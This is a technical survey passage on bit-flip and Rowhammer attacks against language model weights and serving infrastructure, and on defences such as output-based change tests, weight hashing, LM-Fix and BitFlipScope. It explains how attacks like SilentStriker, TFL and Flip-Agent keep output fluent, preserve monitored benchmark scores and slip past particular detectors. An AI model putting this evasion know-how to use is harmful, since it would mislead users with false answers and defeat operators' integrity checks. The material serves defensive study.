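A user who receives only text can't run this check, but can score the answers with a separate language model. This would catch GenBFA's gibberish, but the score may change little if a false answer is fluent. Suppose the separate model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.6 and "Arequipa" a probability of 0.01, and the wrong name doesn't affect the probabilities of later tokens. Writing "Arequipa" instead of "Lima" adds 4.1 nats to the loss at that token. This raises the perplexity of a 14-token answer by about a third, which is probably within the normal variation between answers, and that of a 200-token answer by 2%.

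The SilentStriker reply to the translation request, about being 73 years old and wanting to fly to France, would pass easily if the filter scored the reply alone. Scoring it as a continuation of the request should work much better, because an undamaged model would assign a low probability to almost every word after that request.

### Tests for a changed model

Companies that serve language models can change them without telling their customers, and researchers have developed tests to detect this from outside. These tests need some record of the original model's behaviour but usually don't need correct answers. An attacker who corrupts the weights also changes the served model, so the same tests might catch the attack.

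#### Small differences in a single token

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the model the single letter "x" and record these values for the first token of the reply. The values fluctuate between identical requests, partly because other users' requests share the same computation, so they average over repeated requests and compare the averages from two dates. They then shuffle the results between the two dates many times to see how often chance alone would produce such a large difference.

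The test covered 290 altered copies of five models, made by further training, deleting weights or adding random noise to the weights. The results are given as the area under the curve, which is the probability that an altered model gets a higher test score than an unaltered one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Area under the curve | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
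| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions with known answers | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares longer outputs | 0.670 | $146 |

The known-answer test did nearly as well overall, and the margins of error for the top two overlap. It was worse at detecting very small changes. When the researchers deleted weights, it needed a change at least 64 times as large as the log-probability test did for reliable detection. But a change that only the log-probability test can detect may do no harm, so that test's extra sensitivity is less useful against an attack that makes most answers wrong.

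*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a test that detects changes to a model from its output text alone. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, also return log probabilities. The first step is to find prompts where two tokens tie for the highest score. At the lowest temperature, the setting with the least randomness, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and then the same token appears every time.

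If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 2 · (1/2)³, or 25%, chance of giving the same one three times in a row. With ten draws, the chance falls to 0.2%. B3IT keeps the number of requests low by making three draws on each of five prompts and averaging the differences from earlier samples. It reached an area under the curve of 0.9 across all the changes and 0.87 for a single step of further training.

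Neither group tried bit flips. SilentStriker changes weights in the body of the network, where 50 large changes should disturb nearly every token score, so both tests would probably catch it. TFL's main attack could be much harder to detect this way, because all its flips are in the last layer and each changes the score of only one token, such as "John". That would not affect a tie between "the" and "a", and "John" is unlikely to be among the reported tokens after the prompt "x". A tester worried about this attack could look for prompts where two names tie.

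Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, use the original weights to design more sensitive prompts, for which a small change in the weights greatly changes the entropy. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They also keep the entropy low, so that the undamaged model nearly always gives the same token. With five prompts, they report detecting light further training of the model with up to 98.80% accuracy.

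The paper's guaranteed limit on the probability that the undamaged model departs from its usual token is wrong as stated. The limit is the entropy divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. If the usual token has a probability of 0.9 and one other token has 0.1, the entropy is 0.325. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the limit is then 2.8%, but the true probability is 10%. Low entropy therefore protects against false alarms less than claimed, though the paper's full test also has a separate procedure for controlling them.

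#### When only some answers change

*API-TAIL* (2026) covers the case where a provider answers some requests with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how improbable each answer is under that copy.

z = Σ (surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance)

A token's surprisal is −ln p, and the advertised model's probabilities give its expected value and variance. The test adjusts for an unknown temperature, counts the answers whose surprisal is more than 3 standard deviations above the expected value (z > 3), and compares that count with a threshold. The threshold comes from running the real model under 16 to 19 honest settings for each type of test.

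The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers coming from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test conditions. In one combination, it never detected an older version of the same model that supplied 10% of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when the share was 25%. Two competing tests detected none of the main 10% substitutions after the researchers recalibrated them for the same range of honest settings.

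The substitutes were undamaged models. SilentStriker's off-topic replies would probably get very high scores, because z depends on the question. A single false name is easier to detect in a short answer than in a long one. The undamaged Llama 3.1 8B scores "George" 9 points above "John", so "John" has a surprisal of about 9 where the expected value is close to zero. If the other ten tokens of a short sentence are about as surprising as expected and have a variance of 0.1 each, z is about 9. In a 200-token answer with a variance of 1 per token, z is only 0.6. Even the short sentence might not raise an alarm if it were the only strange answer among 200.

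#### Which change was it?

An alarm from any of these tests is weak evidence of an attack. Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints and found about two changes per endpoint per year at one provider, Fireworks. In 23 days of daily tests on 53 endpoints, they found lasting changes at eight. One provider's public changelog listed one of these changes, a switch to a different model. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that text alone can show that a served model's behaviour has changed, but not which component changed or whether anyone intended it.

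Damage is harder to detect when a check compares only the style of the text. *You've Changed* (2025) measures linguistic features of text from two dates and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Such a test could detect a shift towards shorter sentences, but swapping one capital city for another might leave every feature the same.

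#### A check on flipped bits

In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) tested a check for flipped weights. The check runs the model on a fixed input and compares a stored copy with the numbers the model computes just before choosing a token. This requires access to the inside of the running model, so the operator can use it but a customer cannot.

The researchers ran 500,000 trials on each of ten models, flipping one random bit in each trial. Depending on the model, the check caught 91.1% to 99.8% of the flips with a 200-token input and 8% to 48% with a one-token input. The flips it missed were mostly in the lowest bits, where they did no measurable harm. On one model, the check also caught every tested version of two attacks that remove safety training with 5 to 25 flips.

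Tahmasivand and colleagues didn't test the check against SilentStriker or TFL. Fluent output doesn't help an attacker evade it, because the check doesn't use the text. However, the point where the check takes the numbers it compares could matter for TFL. The paper describes them in one place as coming from the final Transformer layer and in another as coming from the final linear layer. If the check takes them before the layer that computes the token scores, bit flips in that layer can't affect them.

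The researchers also don't report a false-alarm rate. The check requires an exact match, so the fluctuations that Chauvin and colleagues found in served models could break the match without an attack. Running the test input separately under fixed conditions might prevent such false alarms.

### Detecting false answers one at a time

Defenders sometimes assume that they can recognize an attack from the output. *BitFlipScope* (2025) states this assumption in one sentence, then turns to locating the damaged part of the model. When the corrupted output is still fluent, defenders have to recognize false statements, which is also the task of a hallucination detector.

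A common check is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. An undamaged model that doesn't know someone's birth year may give a different year each time. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest this check for subtle faults, along with rewording the question and checking simple facts such as units and dates, but they leave all three to future work and give no error rates.

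The agreement check works only if the corrupted model's answers vary. Suppose it answers "John Adams" with a probability of 0.6 and "George Washington" with a probability of 0.4. At least two of five answers will differ 91% of the time. If the probability of "John Adams" is 0.99, all five answers will be "John Adams" 95% of the time. TFL's search stops as soon as the false answers appear, so they may be only slightly more probable than the true ones, and the check may work. A more patient attacker could continue flipping bits until the false answers had a probability close to 1.

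Asking the question again in different words could be a better test of TFL. If the model gives the false answer only to the original wording, its two answers will conflict.

The program also has to detect when two answers conflict. Sentence embeddings often change very little when a fact changes, so comparing names, dates and numbers directly would be more reliable for short factual answers.

Another approach is to ask a second model the same question. A disagreement may only mean that the second model is wrong, which limits how much one comparison can show. If two undamaged models each get 75% of trivia questions right and their mistakes are independent, both answer correctly only 56% of the time, and most of the remaining 44% would be disagreements.

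### What helps the attacker

A single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model has been corrupted, because intact models also make mistakes. On TriviaQA, SilentStriker raises the share of wrong answers from 25.2% to 87.4%, so the corrupted model is about 3.5 times as likely to answer wrongly. If one deployed copy in 1,000 is corrupted, a wrong answer from a copy raises the probability that it is corrupted from 0.1% to only about 0.35%. Ten wrong answers in a row would raise it to more than 99%, assuming the questions are independent.

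Users can detect this damage from the output only if they recognize wrong answers, and people seldom ask questions they can already answer. They might notice if the generator names the wrong president, but not if it gives a wrong figure in a summary of a report they haven't read. Different users may also see one mistake each and never compare them.

An attacker can preserve a model's scores on the tests that a defender is likely to run. TFL's penalty for side effects already does something close to this. An operator who monitored the model with MMLU, or with WikiText perplexity for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, would be measuring what the attacker had tried to preserve. After an attack on its last layer with the penalty, the DeepSeek model kept 65% accuracy on GSM8K and 52% on TriviaQA, compared with 38% and 22% without the penalty. For the other two models, the corresponding penalty made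 little or no difference to these scores when the attack was limited to the last layer.

Private test questions would make this harder. Hu and colleagues assume that a trusted third party stores their prompts, and warn that an adversary may try to obtain them. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help if they don't contain the attack's trigger. Flip-Agent can make a shopping agent favour one brand when the user asks for "sneakers", and a tester who never uses that word might see nothing wrong.

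Faults that affect many users can also go unnoticed even when no one is trying to hide them. Chauvin and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.

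## Checks on the weights and the memory

An operator can record the correct weights before deployment and later compare the copy in memory with that record. This check doesn't use the model's output, so fluent text doesn't hide an attack from it. SilentStriker's 50 flips leave 50 wrong numbers in memory whether or not the output is fluent. The check would also detect the single flip that made Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison as the first president, and the weights changed by SBFA, which stay within the normal range and so evade only a check for unusually large values.

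### Checksums and hashes

The simplest record is a checksum, such as the sum of all the stored integers. If three weights are 37, 20 and 5, the sum is 62. Flipping the top bit of 37 changes it to −91 and the sum to −66.

A sum is a poor defence against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip, because the changes can cancel. If the program keeps only one byte of the sum, the total wraps around at 256. Flipping the top bit of an INT8 weight moves the sum up or down by 128, so any two such flips leave that byte unchanged. SilentStriker flips 50 top bits, ten at a time within one block of weights, so a one-byte sum would fail to detect any of the attack, even with a separate sum for each block.

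A hash function avoids this problem. It turns any amount of data into a short number that changes unpredictably if even one bit changes. For a standard hash such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find a second set of weights that gives the same number. The operator has to hash the copy in memory, because Rowhammer leaves the file on disk intact. The recorded hash also has to be kept where the attacker can't change it.

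A single hash of the whole model shows that something changed, but not where. If the operator divides 8 GB of weights into 8,000 pieces of 1 MB and stores a 32-byte hash of each, the hashes take up 256 KB. Each mismatch then identifies one changed piece, which the operator can reload from disk.

The model can still give wrong answers between checks. If the operator checks every hour and a flip happens at a random moment, the damaged model runs for half an hour on average and an hour at worst. At one answer every 30 seconds, that is 60 answers on average and up to 120. LM-Fix, the check that runs the model on a fixed input, avoids this delay by testing after the model writes an answer but before the user receives it.

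Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals can also be safe because Rowhammer is slow. They cite an attack on graphics memory that needed about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip. But an attacker can probably do most of that work in advance, while looking for cells that flip. After preparation, each DeepHammer attack took less than ten minutes.

### What a scan costs

In *SilentStriker*, Xu and colleagues dismiss weight checks in one sentence because they consider scanning billions of parameters "prohibitively expensive". They give no measurement, and the arithmetic contradicts their claim.

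When a dense model serves one request, the computer reads nearly all the weights from memory for every token. A scan reads the weights once, so it moves about as much data as generating one token. An 8-billion-parameter INT8 model fills 8 GB, so a scan would take about 0.16 seconds on a device that reads 50 GB per second, an assumed speed for a modest machine.

time for one scan = 8 GB / 50 GB per second = 0.16 seconds

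This device can generate at most about six tokens per second, so a 200-token answer takes at least 32 seconds. One scan per answer adds 0.5% to that time.

Computing a good hash takes longer than reading the data. If we also assume that one processor core hashes 1 GB per second, hashing the whole model takes 8 seconds. The table gives the added time if the model has to pause for each check.

| Schedule | Reading only | Hashing on one core |
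| --- | --- | --- |
| After every 200-token answer | 0.5% | 25% |
| Every ten minutes | 0.03% | 1.3% |
| Every hour | 0.004% | 0.2% |

Hashing the whole model after every answer would be a significant burden on this device. The operator could instead hash a twenty-fifth of the model after each answer, which adds 1% overhead and covers all the weights every 25 answers.

Serving many users at once doesn't increase the work of a scan relative to a generation step, because the computer still reads the weights once for each step. But if a mixture-of-experts model uses a tenth of its weights for each token, a full scan takes about as much work as generating ten tokens.

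Measurements of LM-Fix support the estimate for reading. With a one-token test input, LM-Fix adds one pass through the model to each answer of up to 200 tokens. This slowed the program by 0.3% to 0.7% on ten models, close to the estimated 0.5%. Xu and colleagues' claim is therefore wrong for a periodic scan, though it has some merit for hashing the whole model after every answer on a small device.

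### LM-Fix: checking the weights by running the model

On Llama 3.1 8B in BF16, the one-token version of LM-Fix takes little compute but is weak at detecting bit flips, probably because small changes disappear in rounding before they reach the output. A longer test input gives each wrong weight more chances to affect the result, but it takes more compute. A hash of the same data would catch every flip.

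| Tokens in the test input | Single flips caught | Added time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 17.0% |

Tahmasivand and colleagues recommend 200 tokens, which added 1.0% to 7.7% across the ten models. In their abstract, they claim to detect more than 94% of single flips, but that is the average at this length, and five of the ten models fall below it. Detection approaches 100% when several bits flip at once, so 50 large flips should be easy to catch.

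*BitFlipScope* argues that one fixed input may leave some parts of the network inactive, and that an attacker who knows the input could exploit this. A hash doesn't have that weakness, but LM-Fix tests the computation as well as the stored numbers, so it can catch a fault in the processor's cache that a hash of main memory would miss.

LM-Fix can also repair the model:

1. Clear the cache and repeat the test, in case the fault was only there.
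2. Compare the output of each layer with a stored copy to find the damaged layers.
3. Find the columns of weights that give wrong results, then rotate the table of weights by 90 degrees to find the rows. The damaged weights are where these rows and columns cross.
4. Solve a set of equations for the original values.

As a simple example of the last step, suppose three weights originally added up to 62, and that sum was stored. If only the first is damaged and the other two are 20 and 5, the first must have been 37. Recovering two damaged weights requires two independent equations. LM-Fix stores enough data to restore up to 50 weights per layer, which takes up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory, or roughly 150 to 400 MB for an 8 GB model.

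Repair with LM-Fix was more than 100 times as fast as reloading the whole model. Its advantage would be slightly smaller over an operator who had a hash for each piece of the model and could reload only the damaged pieces.

LM-Fix repaired the damage in every test against two attacks that remove safety training. The researchers didn't test attacks that corrupt the weights but keep the output fluent. These results are the closest evidence, because the two safety-removal attacks leave the text readable.

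### BitFlipScope: finding the damaged part

*BitFlipScope* starts from a model that the operator already suspects. If a clean copy is available, the tool runs both models on the same inputs and compares their internal values after each block of layers. These normally first differ at the first damaged block. The tool then compares the attention and feed-forward parts of that block, hashes their weights, and compares individual weights only where the hashes differ.

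The researchers flipped single bits in four blocks of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and four blocks of an 8-billion-parameter one. The tool found the damaged part in every case, and copying the correct weights back restored the original accuracy.

The researchers claim that their method needs about 17 million comparisons, instead of the 1.9 billion needed to compare all the weights. This count leaves out most of the work, because running both models already means reading nearly all their weights, and because it treats hashing a block of 17 million weights as one operation. Reading two copies of all 1.9 billion weights, at one byte per weight, takes less than a tenth of a second at 50 GB per second. Their argument is stronger when the clean copy is on a distant server, because the network may be slow. Stored hashes would solve that problem too, since the operator would only have to download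 the damaged pieces.

When no clean copy of the weights is available, the tool makes each block's contribution slightly stronger or weaker and measures the model's loss on questions with known answers. Strengthening a damaged block makes the predictions worse, and weakening it makes them better. The full search tries eight settings per block, or 256 for a model with 32 blocks. The researchers then removed the damaged block's contribution. The table gives the accuracy on MMLU.

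| Model | Undamaged | After one flip | After removing the block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

All these flips were chosen by GenBFA's method, which causes accuracy collapse, and the paper doesn't test fluent corruption. SilentStriker should still change internal values enough for a comparison with a clean copy to work, but its damage may be spread over several blocks, which could make it harder to find without a copy. The tool is less suited to TFL's main attack because those flips are in the last layer, after all the blocks that the tool compares or adjusts, but a hash would cover that layer too.

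### FaR: making each flip do less damage

Forget and Rewire (FaR) changes the model in advance so that an attacker has to flip more bits, but it doesn't detect flips. According to *BitFlipScope*, it finds weights that contribute almost nothing and reuses their positions to share the computation done by important weights.

Suppose an important weight of 0.8 multiplies an input of 5 and adds 4 to a sum. Flipping the weight's sign changes its contribution to −4, which lowers the sum by 8. If two weights of 0.4 each multiply that input instead, flipping the sign of one changes their combined contribution from 4 to 0, which lowers the sum by only 4.

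Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JITterFlip*, tested FaR and LM-Fix on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. FaR raised the number of chosen flips needed to double the model's perplexity only from two to six. It is also slow to apply. Its developers reported 237 hours of computation for a model with 334 million parameters, and Wang and colleagues estimate hundreds to thousands of hours for models with 7 or 8 billion. LM-Fix detected, located and repaired all four of the weight flips in its test.

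### Faults that leave the weights intact

The *JITterFlip* test, published in August 2026, was designed mainly to get around both defences. Many services speed up a language model with just-in-time compilation, which turns parts of the model into faster programs while the service runs. Control code on the main processor selects which compiled program to use and sends the work to the graphics card. Flipping one bit in this code can change which program it selects without changing any weight.

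| Protection | Perplexity after a fault in sending work | Response time after a fault in choosing a program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35,831 times as high | 188 times as long |
| FaR | 35,831 times as high | 206 times as long |
| LM-Fix | 37,429 times as high | 184 times as long |

The first fault produced gibberish, while the second left the text unchanged but made it arrive very slowly. A hash check of the weights would pass in both cases.

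The result for LM-Fix is harder to interpret than the one for FaR. If LM-Fix's test input ran through the faulty code that produced gibberish, the output should have differed from the stored one and raised an alarm. Wang and colleagues report the damage but not whether LM-Fix raised an alarm. Even if it did, its repair step would have had no weight to restore.

A fault outside the weights can also produce fluent wrong answers. In *BlockJack*, Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) attacked the table that records where a service keeps the processed text of each request. Changing one entry leaves the weights intact but can make the model read part of another user's text. In 248 medical scenarios, the attack made 5.2% to 41.1% of the answers, depending on the model and the judge, recommend less urgent care while still seeming to fit the patient's question.

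The control code shouldn't change while the service runs, so an operator can hash it as they would the weights. The table of requests changes constantly, so it needs a different check. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, confirmed the problem and proposed a patch that checks whether each entry belongs to the right request.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with the data and uses them to check the data whenever the computer reads it. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the version on NVIDIA's workstation graphics cards, which appears to add one byte for every 16 bytes of data. It corrects one flipped bit in each group and detects two. If three or more bits flip, it may change the wrong bit and pass on bad data without a warning. This protection takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows programs by up to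 10%.

Error-correcting memory is very effective against scattered flips. An 8 GB model has 500 million groups of 16 bytes. If SilentStriker's 50 flips fell at random, the chance that any two shared a group would be about 1 in 400,000, so the memory would almost certainly correct them all. To change one weight silently, an attacker would need at least three flips in the same group, and the faulty correction would have to leave the weight at the desired value. However, the phones and similar devices that SilentStriker targets often lack error-correcting memory.

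The memory also counts the errors it corrects, so a sudden rise in the count can reveal hammering before it does harm. But the counter on these cards becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

### Rowhammer on graphics cards

In 2025, GPUHammer became the first attack to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000, and its developers used the flips to lower a model's accuracy. It produced about 16 flips per gigabyte. GDDRHammer reached 758 on the same card in 2026. With *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues raised the figure to 114,488, and they found between 72,000 and 378,000 across four cards with GDDR6 memory, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. They found none on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested, or on cards with GDDR6X or HBM memory.

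NVIDIA recommends turning on error correction, which stopped the earlier attacks but not this one. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one crashed the card. The researchers also took control of the host computer. They told NVIDIA in April 2026, and the company planned a security notice for 25 August. Some customers can't follow the existing advice because the cloud provider that supplied three of the four cards doesn't let users turn on error correction.

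*GPUThor* reports no damage to a language model, but its results matter for language models because an attacker who gains control of the card's memory can overwrite any number of weights directly, without needing 50 suitable cells. Error correction doesn't detect these changes because it computes new check bits for every ordinary write. A hash would still reveal them unless the attacker can also change the program that checks it.

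### Chosen flips and available flips

One to three chosen bit flips are enough to collapse accuracy in some language models, while SilentStriker uses 50 in INT8 and 100 in FP4. The table shows how this difference affects the chance of placing the chosen bits on cells that can flip. The chances come from the formula of Abumandour and colleagues, using the reported flip rates with error correction off and, again, 1 GiB of memory to choose from.

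| Attack and card | One chosen bit | Three chosen bits | Fifty chosen bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUHammer, A6000 | 0.05% | about 4 × 10^−12 | below 10^−200 |
| GDDRHammer, A6000 | 2.3% | about 5 × 10^−7 | below 10^−160 |
| GPUThor, A6000 | 97% | 33% | about 10^−58 |
| GPUThor, A5000 | over 99.9% | 94% | about 10^−34 |

The formula assumes that the attacker can move the model in 4 KB pieces. Graphics cards often use larger pieces, which would lower the odds. Having several suitable targets would raise them. SBFA's search found 52 single flips that could each ruin Llama 3.1 8B, and at GDDRHammer's rate the chance of placing at least one is about 70%. An attacker could also restrict SilentStriker's search to cells that flip, as DeepHammer did with classifiers, but Xu and colleagues didn't try this.

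Many of the published bit flips were simulated rather than induced in memory. Wang and colleagues list GenBFA, SBFA, SilentStriker and BitHydra among the attacks that choose bits and only simulate the flips. BLADE and NMT-Stroke also simulate their flips. Wang and colleagues count Hong and colleagues' 2019 work as a physical attack, but its Rowhammer results were also simulated.

DeepHammer flipped bits in main memory to damage classifiers. For language models, *BlockJack* lists two physical attacks on the weights, PrisonBreak in graphics memory and TFL in main memory. PrisonBreak targets safety training, so TFL is better evidence that a physical attack can corrupt a model while keeping its output fluent, though the full TFL attack ran on an old desktop.
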